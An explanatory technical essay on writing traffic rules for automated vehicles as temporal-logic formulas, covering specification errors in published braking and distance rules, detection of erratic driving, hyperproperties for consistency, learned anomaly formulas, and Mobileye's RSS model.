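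Both verdicts seem sensible, but they depend on the reaction time. At a gap of 30 m, the monitor flags the braking if the reaction time is 0.3 seconds but passes it if the reaction time is one second, because the safe distance is then 32.1 m, which is longer than the gap. A longer reaction time makes the distance rule stricter and the braking rule more lenient because both rules use the same safe-distance predicate. The distance rule requires the car to keep the safe distance, and the braking rule excuses braking when the car is closer than that. An engineer who adjusts the reaction time with only the distance rule in mind will unintentionally change the braking rule too.

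### The definition as printed

These verdicts follow the restatement in words. The definition printed in the 2020 paper is different. With a for acceleration, it reads:

unnecessary braking ⟺ (a_ego < 0 → (A ∨ B))

A: there is no vehicle for which (it is ahead in the lane ∧ a_ego < −2)

B: there is a vehicle for which (it is ahead in the lane ∧ safe distance kept ∧ a_ego − a_vehicle < −2)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The arrow causes a problem because, in logic, "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. A car cruising at a steady 30 m/s has an acceleration of zero, so "a_ego < 0" is false, the whole right-hand side is true, and the definition classifies the car as braking unnecessarily. It does the same for a car that is speeding up, so a driver could satisfy the rule only by braking for the entire recording. Maierhofer and colleagues report that 94.93% of vehicles satisfied it, so the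 program they ran must have used a different definition, presumably with "and" in place of the arrow.

Replacing the arrow with "and" is not enough, because the threshold in A is in the wrong place. The restated rule has two separate conditions, that no vehicle is ahead and that the ego vehicle brakes harder than 2 m/s². In the printed version the threshold sits inside the "there is no vehicle" clause. If the ego vehicle brakes gently, no vehicle can satisfy the bracket in A, whatever the traffic, so A is true and the monitor flags the braking. A driver who slows at 0.5 m/s² on an empty road would fail. Nearly every car slows a little at some point, so this version can't have produced 94.93% either. A definition that matches the words would be:

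unnecessary braking ⟺ a_ego < 0 ∧ ((no vehicle ahead in the lane ∧ a_ego < −2) ∨ B)

A year later Gressenbuch and Althoff replaced the braking rule in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), but for other reasons, and they do not mention either slip. They objected that the old rule was not robust to the accelerations of vehicles ahead. If the leader speeds up at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle eases off at 1 m/s², the difference is −2.5 and the monitor flags a perfectly gentle manoeuvre. Their version is:

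brakes abruptly → (there is a vehicle directly ahead ∧ (safe distance not kept ∨ ego vehicle not braking abruptly relative to it))

The new definition always allows braking at less than 2 m/s². It also considers only the vehicle directly ahead, identified by a predicate like the one in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020). In a queue, the ego vehicle and its leader might both brake at 4 m/s² while a third car, further ahead, keeps a steady speed. Clause B of the old definition applies to any vehicle ahead in the lane, so the monitor compares the ego vehicle with the third car and flags the ego vehicle for braking when its leader does.

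The table gives the verdicts for a few situations. All the cars start at 30 m/s, and the braking figures are in m/s².

| What the ego vehicle does | Restated rule | Printed definition | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed, empty lane | pass | flag | pass |
| Brakes at 0.5, empty lane | pass | flag | pass |
| Brakes at 3, empty lane | flag | flag | flag |
| Brakes at 3, leader 40 m ahead brakes at 0.5 | flag | flag | flag |
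| Brakes at 3, leader 10 m ahead brakes at 0.5 | pass | pass | pass |
| Brakes at 1, leader 40 m ahead accelerates at 1.5 | flag | flag | pass |
| Brakes at 4 with leader 40 m ahead, third car 100 m ahead holds its speed | pass | flag | pass |

The 2021 paper also has a sign error. It defines the robustness of "brakes abruptly" as a_ego − a_abrupt, where a_abrupt is the −2 m/s² threshold. For a car braking at 3 m/s², that gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the predicate is false when it should be true. Taken literally, the rule would require a justification from every car that is not braking hard, and would flag every such car with a clear lane ahead. Gressenbuch and Althoff found violations in only 0.02% of time steps, so their software presumably had the sign right.

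These are typical specification errors. The English sentence is sensible and the formula appears to match it, but the two give different results for a car driving at constant speed. Writing rules down at least makes such errors possible to find. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) complain in *No More Traffic Tickets* that traffic rules are usually implicit in various fragments of a vehicle's software, and they want developers to state them explicitly in one place. A reader can check a written definition against that case by hand, but the same mistake would be much harder to notice if it were spread over several modules of a motion planner.

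### What 2,500 recorded vehicles can show

The test recordings came mainly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and each lasted several seconds. These are the shares of vehicles that kept each rule throughout:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| Not passing faster traffic lanes on the right | 99.17% |
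| No stopping; no reversing or U-turns; emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these together | 36.56% |

If 37% of vehicles fail the distance rule, the drivers may be following too closely or the formula may be too strict, and the compliance rate alone can't show which. The formula may account for some of the failures. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the rule is lenient when both cars travel at the same speed but demanding when one catches up with another. A car at 36 m/s behind a lorry at 22.2 m/s needs a gap of about 52 m, and a driver who is about to pull out and overtake will often be closer than that. The "always" in the formula also means that a vehicle fails if it breaks the rule even once. When Gressenbuch and Althoff counted time steps in highD instead of vehicles, the distance rule failed in only 11.47% of them.

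Their count for the speed rule is stranger. They found speeding in 36.65% of time steps, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues found it in 22% of vehicles. The share of time steps could be this much higher only if speeding vehicles stayed in view much longer than other vehicles, but fast cars leave view sooner. The two papers probably used different samples or speed limits. Either way, a compliance rate from one sample of a dataset may not hold for another.

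The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles failed at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have failed two or more. The drivers who sped and the drivers who followed too closely were almost entirely different people, perhaps because it is difficult to speed without open road. This pattern is plausible for a motorway, which counts slightly in favour of the formulas.

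The perfect scores are less informative, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or turned round. The recordings show that these rules raised no false alarms, but not that they "do not create false-negative results", as Maierhofer and colleagues conclude. With no violations to detect, a monitor that passed every car would also have scored 100%. For their later rules on junctions, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff added hand-made scenarios in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), because recordings may not contain every situation. One scenario tests whether the monitor detects a car that fails to give way.

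They also looked into some of the failures. About 10% of vehicles broke the stop-line rule, mostly by rolling through slowly or by stopping on the line or just past it, so the formula was catching real, if minor, offences. Just over 5% of vehicles, about 130 cars, failed the braking rule in the 2020 paper, but Maierhofer and colleagues do not report what those drivers were braking for. If half of them had a good reason, the monitor has a serious problem with false alarms, and the reported compliance rate would still be 94.93%.

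### Reasons the formula leaves out

Suppose a driver brakes at 3 m/s² because a child is standing at the kerb, looking the other way. The monitor flags the braking because it exceeds the threshold and there is no vehicle ahead. It would also flag braking for a mattress on the road or a siren. Maierhofer and colleagues list the braking rule among their general rules, separately from those that apply only to motorways, so it also covers roads where children are more likely to be nearby.

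The mattress case was dropped between two of the four steps. The restated rule covers it by mentioning an "obstacle" in front of the ego vehicle, but the predicate quantifies only over the set of *vehicles*. A lawyer could have approved the restated rule without learning that the formula covered less.

The rule can also penalise anticipation. Suppose a lorry in the right-hand lane starts to indicate while a car approaches in the lane to its left. A careful driver brakes at 3 m/s² straight away, and the monitor flags the braking as unjustified because the lorry is not yet in the car's lane. A less attentive driver waits until the lorry has pulled out 10 m in front and then brakes much harder. The monitor does not flag this braking, because the car is now closer to the lorry than the safe distance.

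The rule also misses some violations. A driver who closes to 10 m behind another car at 30 m/s can then brake violently for no reason without breaking it. That driver would break the distance rule, so the braking rule makes sense only as part of the set. But a driver who brakes at 1.9 m/s² to annoy the car behind breaks neither rule.

An engineer can add some of the missing reasons as new predicates. A predicate for the child would require the car to detect her, and would need thresholds for how close she is to the road and perhaps for which way she is facing. Detecting a siren requires a microphone, since a trace of positions and speeds contains no sound. Each addition covers one more case, and managing the growing list of exceptions is itself a problem. The junction rules from 2022 instead kept the list short by leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers.

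Those junction rules also contain a predicate for *causing* another vehicle to brake. It holds when a vehicle is at most 15 m ahead of another that brakes at 1 m/s² or more. This is a workable guess, but the predicate also holds when the driver behind brakes for an unrelated reason, such as an animal in the road.

Regulators ask for somewhat more detail. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025), a form for manufacturers with autonomous vehicle permits, has columns for the highest braking rate and for the object's type, range and closing rate. A manufacturer could enter a child or a mattress as the object type, but a siren would fit less well because the columns describe an object at a distance.

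Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict rule violations up to four seconds ahead, but the networks failed to predict unnecessary braking more than about two seconds ahead. They attributed this partly to such braking being rare and partly to it having, by definition, no apparent reason that a network could learn to recognise. But if a driver braked for something that the drone recordings don't include, that would be just as hard to predict. The poor result fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it how much of the flagged braking was unnecessary.

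### Driving too slowly

The formal rule on traffic flow also omits the law's general exception for good reasons. German law forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that one impedes other traffic. The ego vehicle satisfies the formula if its speed is less than 15 m/s below a reference speed, or if a similarly slow vehicle is ahead of it in the lane. The reference speed is the lowest of several limits, including the posted limit and the maximum for the type of vehicle. For motorways without a posted limit, the paper uses a suggested speed of 36.66 m/s, about 132 km/h.

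A car driving at 22 m/s (79 km/h) on an empty motorway without a speed limit passes because it is 14.66 m/s below the reference speed. Lorries have a maximum speed of 22.22 m/s in the paper, so one could drive at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) on an empty motorway and still pass. Almost any driving satisfies this rule, so the compliance rate of 99.79% is unsurprising.

Tightening the tolerance to 5 m/s would catch the lorry, but it would also flag every car below 114 km/h on an open motorway, including many that hold nobody up. The formula doesn't check whether there is a vehicle behind. Without that check, a wide tolerance may be the only way to avoid frequent false alarms.

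Both rules also judge each moment separately. Suppose a car alone on a motorway without a speed limit slows from 36 to 22 m/s over ten seconds, speeds up again over the next ten, and repeats this for an hour. If it brakes evenly, its deceleration is 1.4 m/s², which is below the threshold. Its speed never falls far enough to break the traffic-flow rule. The monitor would pass the whole drive, although passengers would probably find it unpleasant.

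## Describing erratic driving as a pattern over time

A car that slows from 36 to 22 m/s and speeds up again every twenty seconds can pass every rule that applies to a single moment, because each speed and each use of the brakes is acceptable on its own. Passengers object to the repetition, which a monitor can detect only by checking a longer stretch of the trace.

"Erratic" covers several habits, which show up in different signals. The periods in the table are approximate, and the last column lists sensible driving that produces much the same signal.

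| Sign | Signal that shows it | Period to watch | Sensible driving that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | Sideways offset from the lane centre | 5 to 20 seconds | Steering round potholes |
| Repeated starts and stops | Speed | 1 to 2 minutes | Moving up in a queue |
| Abandoned lane changes | Distance to the lane divider, indicator | About 10 seconds | Pulling back because a car has appeared alongside |
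| Sharp changes of acceleration | Acceleration and its rate of change | About 1 second | Reacting to a near miss |
| Hesitation at junctions | Speed, distance to the line, gaps in the cross traffic | 5 to 30 seconds | Waiting because a parked van blocks the view |

Hesitation takes the most information to detect. A car that waits 20 seconds at a junction is hesitating only if it passed up usable gaps in traffic, so the monitor has to measure those gaps as well as the car's speed.

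In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues classify the signal shapes that engineers most often need to describe. Two of them, spikes and oscillations, fit erratic driving. A *spike* is a short-lived, relatively large rise or fall, such as the dip in acceleration when a driver brakes hard for a moment. An *oscillation* is a repeated variation with an amplitude and a period. A car that weaves oscillates in sideways position, and one that keeps slowing down and speeding up oscillates in speed.

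Even a spike is hard to pin down. Boufaied and colleagues count 16 features in the literature for detecting one, so two engineers could both ban "spikes in acceleration" and mean different things. One definition, from work on automotive control, uses only the slope of the signal. Adapted to a stab at the brake, with illustrative thresholds, it becomes:

jerk < −3 ∧ F≤2s (jerk > 3)

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. If acceleration falls from zero at 4 m/s³ for a quarter of a second and then recovers at the same rate, braking peaks at 1 m/s². If the fall lasts a full second, braking reaches 4 m/s². The formula holds in both cases because it measures only how steeply acceleration falls, not how far. Boufaied and colleagues reject the definition for this reason.

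### A formula for weaving

Let d be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. A simple rule against weaving is that the car must never be more than 0.4 m left of centre, then within 4 seconds more than 0.4 m right, then within 4 seconds more than 0.4 m left again:

G ¬(d < −0.4 ∧ F≤4s (d > 0.4 ∧ F≤4s (d < −0.4)))

Three cars show what it does:

- A tired driver drifts 0.6 m to either side of the centre, and each full cycle takes 6 seconds. The car goes from its leftmost point to its rightmost in 3 seconds and is back on the left 3 seconds later. The monitor flags it, which is a correct alarm.
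- A driver at 15 m/s steers 0.5 m left of centre round a pothole, then 0.5 m right round another one 30 m further on, and swings 0.45 m left while straightening up. The monitor flags this too, which is a false alarm.
- A car weaves 0.35 m to either side every 4 seconds for ten minutes. It never leaves the 0.4 m band, so the monitor passes all 150 cycles. That is a missed violation.

The robustness values are −0.2, −0.05 and +0.05 m. The pothole driver wrongly fails and the persistent weaver wrongly passes, with only 10 cm between them. The weaver's ride may also be the least comfortable of the three. In a regular side-to-side motion, the peak sideways acceleration is the amplitude times (2π / period)², or about 0.86 m/s² for the 0.35 m weave and 0.66 m/s² for the tired driver's larger but slower one.

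Moving the threshold doesn't help much. At 0.3 m the monitor flags the persistent weaver but still flags the pothole driver too. At 0.46 m it no longer flags the pothole driver, but only because that driver's last swing was 0.45 m, and it misses more weaving.

A few test drives would reveal other faults in the formula. It detects only left-right-left, so it misses a driver who swerves right-left-right around the same potholes in mirror image. Lane changes can also cause false alarms, because the offset is measured from the centre of the current lane and jumps when the car crosses a divider. In lanes 3.5 m wide, it jumps from 1.75 to −1.75 m when the car moves right. A driver who quickly crosses two dividers to reach a motorway exit therefore produces left, right and left again, and the monitor flags the manoeuvre. An engineer could avoid this by measuring the offset from the centre of the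 original lane until the manoeuvre is over.

The formula is harder to fix for a car that weaves about an off-centre line. If the car swings 0.6 m to either side of a line 0.5 m right of centre, its offset runs from −0.1 to 1.1 m, so it is never more than 0.4 m to the left and it passes. The rule should limit the size of the swing, but standard STL compares signals with fixed thresholds and cannot store a value to compare with a later one. Boufaied and colleagues point out that STL therefore cannot constrain the amplitude of an oscillation. STL*, an extension designed partly for oscillations, adds a "freeze" operator that stores the value. With it, the rule can forbid the offset from moving 0.8 m to the right of the stored value within 4 seconds and then 0.8 m back within another 4.

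### Counting swerves

The pothole driver swerved once, while the tired driver kept swerving. A limit of three swerves a minute would separate them, but it requires a definition of a swerve. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that translates written requirements into STL, distinguishes a state such as "is above 0.4 m" from the event of going above it. The monitor should count events, because at ten samples a second, a one-second excursion contains ten samples beyond the threshold, and a monitor that counted samples would report ten swerves. An offset that hovers around 0.4 m could also cross it several times in a second, so it is sensible to require the car to return to within, say, 0.2 m of the centre before another swerve can begin.

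Even with "swerve" defined as an event, a rule against four swerves in a minute is hard to express by nesting operators, as in "a swerve, then eventually another", and so on up to four. If each "eventually" has a limit of 60 seconds, the four swerves can be spread over three minutes. If each has a limit of 20 seconds, they must fall within a minute, but the formula misses swerves at 0, 5, 10 and 50 seconds because the last gap is 40 seconds. Because "eventually" includes the present moment, one swerve can also count as all four unless the formula prevents it. An engineer could instead list every possible combination of times, but at ten samples a second there are about 36 million ways to place three more swerves in the minute after the first.

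Logicians have known about this limitation for a long time. According to Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli first noticed that simple counting properties seemed impossible to express in the popular timed logics. One of these is metric interval temporal logic, on which STL builds. It cannot express "at most k events in every M time units", which is exactly the form of the swerve rule. Hunter (2012), in *The expressiveness of MTL with counting*, and Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, studied logics with an added operator for "at least n times within this interval". With such an operator the rule is short:

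G ¬(at least 4 swerves within 60 s)

Counting formulas are easy to get wrong, even for specialists. Ho and Madnani give counterexamples to a previously proposed equivalence for counting events in a window that starts in the future.

An engineer can use an ordinary program to count the swerves in the last 60 seconds, add that count to the trace as an extra signal, and then write G (count ≤ 3) in standard STL. Most people would probably do this. The disadvantage is that a swerve is then defined in the code that prepares the trace, so someone who reads only the formula won't see the definition.

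Another extension adds up time instead of events. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an operator for the total time that a condition holds within a window, along with an online monitoring algorithm. One example is an electrical standard that lets voltage exceed a certain level for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total in any minute. The paper tests the monitor on models of a small power grid and an artificial pancreas, but the operator suits driving too. A rule could require the car to be within 0.4 m of the lane centre for at least 50 seconds of every minute. The tired driver fails because he is outside that band for about 32 seconds a minute, while the pothole driver is outside it for perhaps 2 seconds and passes.

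The next table compares the rules on the four cars described so far and a fifth that stays 0.5 m right of centre.

| Car | Acceptable to most people? | Weaving formula | Two swings of 0.8 m (STL*) | More than 3 swerves a minute | More than 10 s a minute outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts by 0.6 m | no | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Avoids two potholes | yes | flag | flag | pass | pass |
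| Weaves by 0.35 m | no | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Weaves by 0.6 m about the wrong line | no | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| Steady, 0.5 m right of centre | yes | pass | pass | pass | flag |

Counting swerves works best, and a lower threshold can improve it further. If a swerve begins at 0.3 m, the driver who weaves by 0.35 m makes 30 a minute and fails, while the driver avoiding potholes still makes three and passes. The threshold can be this low because a few small swerves no longer cause a failure. The count would still flag a careful driver who meets four potholes in a minute, and the 0.3 m threshold would need to be checked against real drivers' lane-keeping.

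### Different responses to similar situations

A driver can also be erratic even when each trip looks acceptable on its own. Suppose a car approaches a zebra crossing at 10 m/s on Monday while somebody waits to cross. It starts braking 40 m away, at a gentle 1.25 m/s². On Tuesday, in the same conditions, it starts braking 20 m away, at 2.5 m/s². Either way of braking might be fine as a habit, but a car that switches between them for no visible reason seems erratic.

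A formula about a single trace cannot forbid inconsistency between traces. If Monday's trace and Tuesday's trace each satisfy the formula, then the pair is allowed, because each trace is checked separately. Consistency is a hyperproperty, like the requirement to take the shortest route, so checking it requires comparing traces.

Computer scientists first extended LTL for this purpose. The result, HyperLTL, puts phrases such as "for all traces" in front of an LTL formula. Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals*, introduced HyperSTL, which does the same for STL. In that style, a consistency rule for the crossing could be:

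for all traces p and q: G (situations alike so far → |a_p − a_q| < 1)

Here a_p and a_q are the car's accelerations in the two traces. If both traces begin 40 m from the crossing, the accelerations immediately differ by 1.25 m/s², and the pair breaks the rule.

The closest application so far concerns cars' emissions, not their driving. In *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) looked for software that cheats in diesel emission tests. Their principle is that a small change in a system's input should not cause a drastic change in its output. If a slightly altered test drive produces far higher emissions than the official one, the software may have been written to pass the official test.

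A human tester who follows the prescribed speeds slightly late can be at a very different speed from the official drive at the same instant. An earlier definition of doping treated two such drives as unlike, so the difference in their emissions could not count as evidence of cheating. Biewer and colleagues developed HyperSTL*, which can match each moment of one trace with a nearby moment of the other, and their new definition flagged a case of doping that the earlier one had missed. A crossing monitor would need something similar, because pedestrians step off the kerb at different moments. HyperLTL would not work because it compares traces strictly in step, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) notes.

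Hyperproperties are harder to monitor because, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains, the monitor has to consider sets of traces. The work involved depends on whether the number of traces has a limit and whether they arrive in parallel. A fleet of cars keeps producing new trips, so the monitor must store old traces, or summaries of them, and compare each new trace with those. A thousand approaches to one crossing make 499,500 pairs. Proving consistency for all possible trips is even harder. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) reports that a program to verify HyperSTL formulas against a model of the system would be very difficult to build. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) takes a statistical approach, using a probabilistic version of the logic. That may suit driving better, since a car isn't expected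 to brake identically every time.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which situations are alike. If a pedestrian on one trip was facing away from the road and the traces don't record it, the monitor will report an inconsistency even though the car had a good reason to behave differently. The monitor also compares trips in pairs, so its verdict doesn't identify which trip was bad. It won't flag a car that always brakes too late, because that behavior is consistent.

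### Learning a formula for normal driving

Someone has to think of the pattern before writing any of these rules. The alternative is to learn a description of normal behaviour from recordings and flag whatever doesn't fit. Kong, Jones and Belta (2017) do this with STL in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*. Their method learns both the formula's structure and its numbers, whereas earlier methods mostly needed an engineer to supply the structure and fitted only the numbers.

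The search starts with simple formulas, each requiring one signal to be above or below a threshold, always or eventually, during some interval. The program adjusts the numbers to fit the recordings, discards the worst formulas and combines better ones with "and" or "or". A penalty on length keeps the result readable. Robustness guides the search, so a formula that gets a trace badly wrong gets a larger penalty than one that gets it slightly wrong. If the recordings are labelled, the search tries to minimise false alarms and missed anomalies together.

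The choice between "and" and "or" depends on which error is more common. A formula that misses many anomalies accepts too many traces, so it needs an extra condition joined by "and". Kong and colleagues give this rule for the version that learns from traces as they arrive, but they give the opposite rule for the offline version.

They tested the method on 100 simulated tracks of ships approaching a harbour. Half were normal, and the rest imitated human trafficking or a terrorist attack. The learned formula required a ship to stay on the correct side of two lines during particular time intervals, and its reported error rate was 0.095. That would be 9.5 of the 100 ships, so the figure may be an average over several runs. The version that learns from tracks as they arrive misclassified 177 of 2,000, an error rate of 0.0885.

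In another test the recordings had no labels, a setting that *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jones, Kong and Belta, 2014) had already explored. The program received 50 simulated recordings of a train's speed, and in seven of them an attacker had disabled all the brakes. The learned formula required the speed to dip below 24.9 m/s during one interval and to exceed 17.66 m/s during another, and it separated the attacked recordings from the normal ones without error. This is a good result without labels, but a train with no brakes is an easy anomaly to spot, and Kong and colleagues report the score on the same 50 recordings from which the program learned.

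An error rate of 9% would be a serious problem on the road, where bad driving is much rarer than in these datasets. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is erratic and the monitor misjudges 9% of erratic drives and 9% of good ones. In 100,000 drives, it would catch 91 of the 100 erratic ones but also flag 8,991 good ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The method can also learn only rules that its formulas can express. The formulas compare single signals to thresholds and cannot count events or store values, so a program trained on lane-keeping data could learn a band like 0.4 m but not a limit of three swerves a minute.

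### Unusual driving that is good driving

Using such a method to judge driving assumes that unusual driving is bad driving. A driver might swerve 1.5 m to the left because a child has run into the road. Few recordings contain this kind of manoeuvre, so a formula learned from ordinary traffic will very probably flag it. The same formula will accept driving at 58 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if most of the recorded drivers did that.

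Labels solve part of the problem, because an expert could mark the swerve as normal. But Kong and colleagues assume that no trace could come from both normal and anomalous behaviour. If the trace contains only the car's own position and speed, a driver who swerves to avoid a child and one who swerves while reading a text message can produce identical traces. Any formula must then classify both drivers the same way, however many labelled examples the program has.

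Adding the child's position to the trace makes the two cases distinguishable, and a labelled example could then show the difference. Without labels, the swerve would probably still be flagged, because children running into the road are rare too. The test should be whether the response was unusual for that situation, but a fleet may have only a handful of similar situations to compare it with. A driver who never notices the child and carries straight on produces an ordinary trace of position and speed until the collision.

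## Writing rules about what other drivers expect

A trace records movements but not drivers' expectations about future movements. Suppose a car stops hard at a green light with another car 40 m behind it. The stop counts as bad driving in large part because the driver behind expected the car to keep going, but the trace contains only the positions and speeds of the two cars as they slow down.

A monitor must use something measurable in place of other drivers' expectations. Researchers have tried fixed assumptions about how people drive, the effects of one car on another, and the output of programs that predict traffic. Ordinary rules such as lane-keeping also make a car easier to predict, though only indirectly.

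### Assuming how everyone will drive

Mobileye's RSS takes the approach of fixed assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it from five informal rules:

- Never run into the car in front.
- When moving in ahead of another car, leave its driver enough room to respond safely.
- Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
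- Take extra care where something blocks the view.
- Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so does not lead to a different one.

No driver can allow for everything that others might do. A driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent neighbouring cars from steering into theirs, and could avoid every such position only by not driving. People therefore make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers. These numbers describe what a driver is entitled to expect, which may differ from what the driver would predict.

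For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a_acc is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
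- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear driver has to allow for from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. This formula is more pessimistic than the one for German motorways, because the rear car may still be speeding up when the front car brakes, and may then brake much more gently than the front car does.

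In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) chose values they considered reasonable for average passenger cars: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 5.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 10 m/s² for the front car. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car covers 15.7 m before it reacts and another 134.1 m while braking, and the front car needs 45 m to stop, so the safe gap is about 105 m. The German motorway parameters gave 11.1 m for the same two cars. Most of the difference comes from the rear car's braking, since raising b_min from 4 to 10 m/s² reduces the RSS gap to about 24 m.

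Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the parameters involves a trade-off. A high value for b_max covers more of what a front car might do, but it also makes the rear car drive more cautiously. If b_max were infinite, every car would have to treat the car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values.

Assumed numbers can also misrepresent how people drive. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo researchers, describes a test of two model drivers from UN Regulation No. 157 against recorded human driving. One model generally reacted to hazards later than people did, and the other reacted earlier.

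### What a driver owes once the gap is unsafe

Falling below the safe gap does not in itself break RSS. It creates a duty to act, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the *proper response*. When one car is following another, the duty has three parts:

- For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_acc.
- After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
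- The front car must not brake harder than b_max while the gap is unsafe.

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then stop drifting, and it requires a small margin to remain between them. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because cars in separate lanes can safely drive side by side. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that closes in on another ahead in the same lane must brake, while a car that drifts towards one beside it must stop drifting.

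Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide on a road with parallel lanes if all of them respond properly to danger. Two cars can collide only after their situation has become dangerous, and the proper response has to end the danger before they touch. The proof repeats this argument for each dangerous period and each pair of cars. The proof can treat pairs separately because a car's duties toward different cars never conflict. For example, if a car has to brake by different amounts for three other cars, braking by the largest amount satisfies all three duties.

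### RSS as a temporal-logic formula

Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated the rules for following distance and sideways distance into STL. Their formula for following has this form:

G ((gap safe ∧ X gap unsafe) → X proper response)

The operator X means "at the next measurement". The left-hand side is true when the gap becomes unsafe, and the right-hand side then requires the accelerations described above until the gap is safe again. The formula expresses this requirement with the operator "release" instead of "until". An "until" formula would fail if the recording stopped before the gap was safe again, even if the car was still responding properly. With "release", the car passes in that case.

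The monitor checked 29 recorded motorway scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of test scenarios, and reported unsafe behaviour in 5.9% of cases. Scenes contained 48 cars on average, and the monitor compared each car with about nine neighbours, for a total of roughly 12,250 comparisons. The 722 violations are 5.9% of those comparisons, so the percentage refers to pairs of cars. The share of cars with at least one violation could be considerably higher.

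The low figure is still surprising, because 37% of vehicles broke the German distance rule, which has a much shorter safe gap. The left-hand side of the formula probably explains much of the difference. A driver who follows 40 m behind another car at 30 m/s for the whole recording is always far inside the 105 m safe gap, but the gap never changes from safe to unsafe, so the formula never requires a response. Hekmatnejad and colleagues noticed this and added a rule for cars that start too close, which raised the total to 12.3%. However, the added rule accepts a sideways response in place of braking, so a tailgater who holds a steady line seems to satisfy it.

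The sideways results look less reliable. Of the 722 violations, 492 concerned sideways movement, and in 444 of those the deciding factor was sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², which would be a violent swerve on a motorway. Hekmatnejad and colleagues calculated speed and acceleration at intervals of 0.1 seconds. If they calculated them from changes in position, an error of 1.5 cm in a single position could produce a false reading of 3 m/s². Some of the recorded swerves may therefore be measurement errors.

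They also followed one pair of cars in detail. A car changed lanes and ended up about 20 m ahead of another, which was less than the safe gap. The gap then became safe twice, each time for no more than about a tenth of a second. When the later safe period ended, 5.8 seconds into the recording, the rear car had half a second to start braking at 4 m/s², but it never did. The formula's robustness was −7, set by the braking requirement at 6.4 seconds, which corresponds to the rear car accelerating at 3 m/s² when it should have been braking at 4 m/s².

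The rear driver was perhaps careless, but had a duty to brake only because of those brief moments. Without them, the gap would never have gone from safe to unsafe in that lane. The sideways distance would have become unsafe last, so the driver who cut in would have been responsible.

Response time also has a large effect on the number of violations. In one busy scene, the monitor found 90 violations with a response time of 0.3 seconds, 204 with 0.5 seconds and 606 with 2 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that most human driving satisfies RSS, provided that drivers react fast.

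Arechiga (2019) took a similar approach in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*. He wrote a set of STL contracts for the software that controls a car, and traffic is free of collisions if everyone follows them. He also gave preliminary evidence that the contracts are no stricter than existing guidelines for safe human driving. This matters because rules can prevent all collisions and still be too strict for normal driving.

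Both guarantees depend on *all* drivers following the rules, which they won't do on a public road. A monitor can still check whether a particular car followed them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Mansion, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) builds on the RSS distance to define, in STL, dangerous traffic situations from an international standard.

### Satisfying RSS and still baffling everyone

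The car that stopped at the green light may have followed all of these rules. RSS allows a front car to brake for any reason, at any rate up to b_max, and makes the driver behind responsible for leaving enough room to stop. A car could therefore stop at every green light and still satisfy RSS, even though the drivers behind it couldn't predict what it would do next.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues support the general point, though they do not direct it at RSS. They argue that good driving includes both safe driving and "socially-aware" behaviour in situations with no clear safety stakes. They class RSS among the models that guarantee no crashes if every driver adopts them, and find that existing models of good behaviour tend to have a narrow scope.

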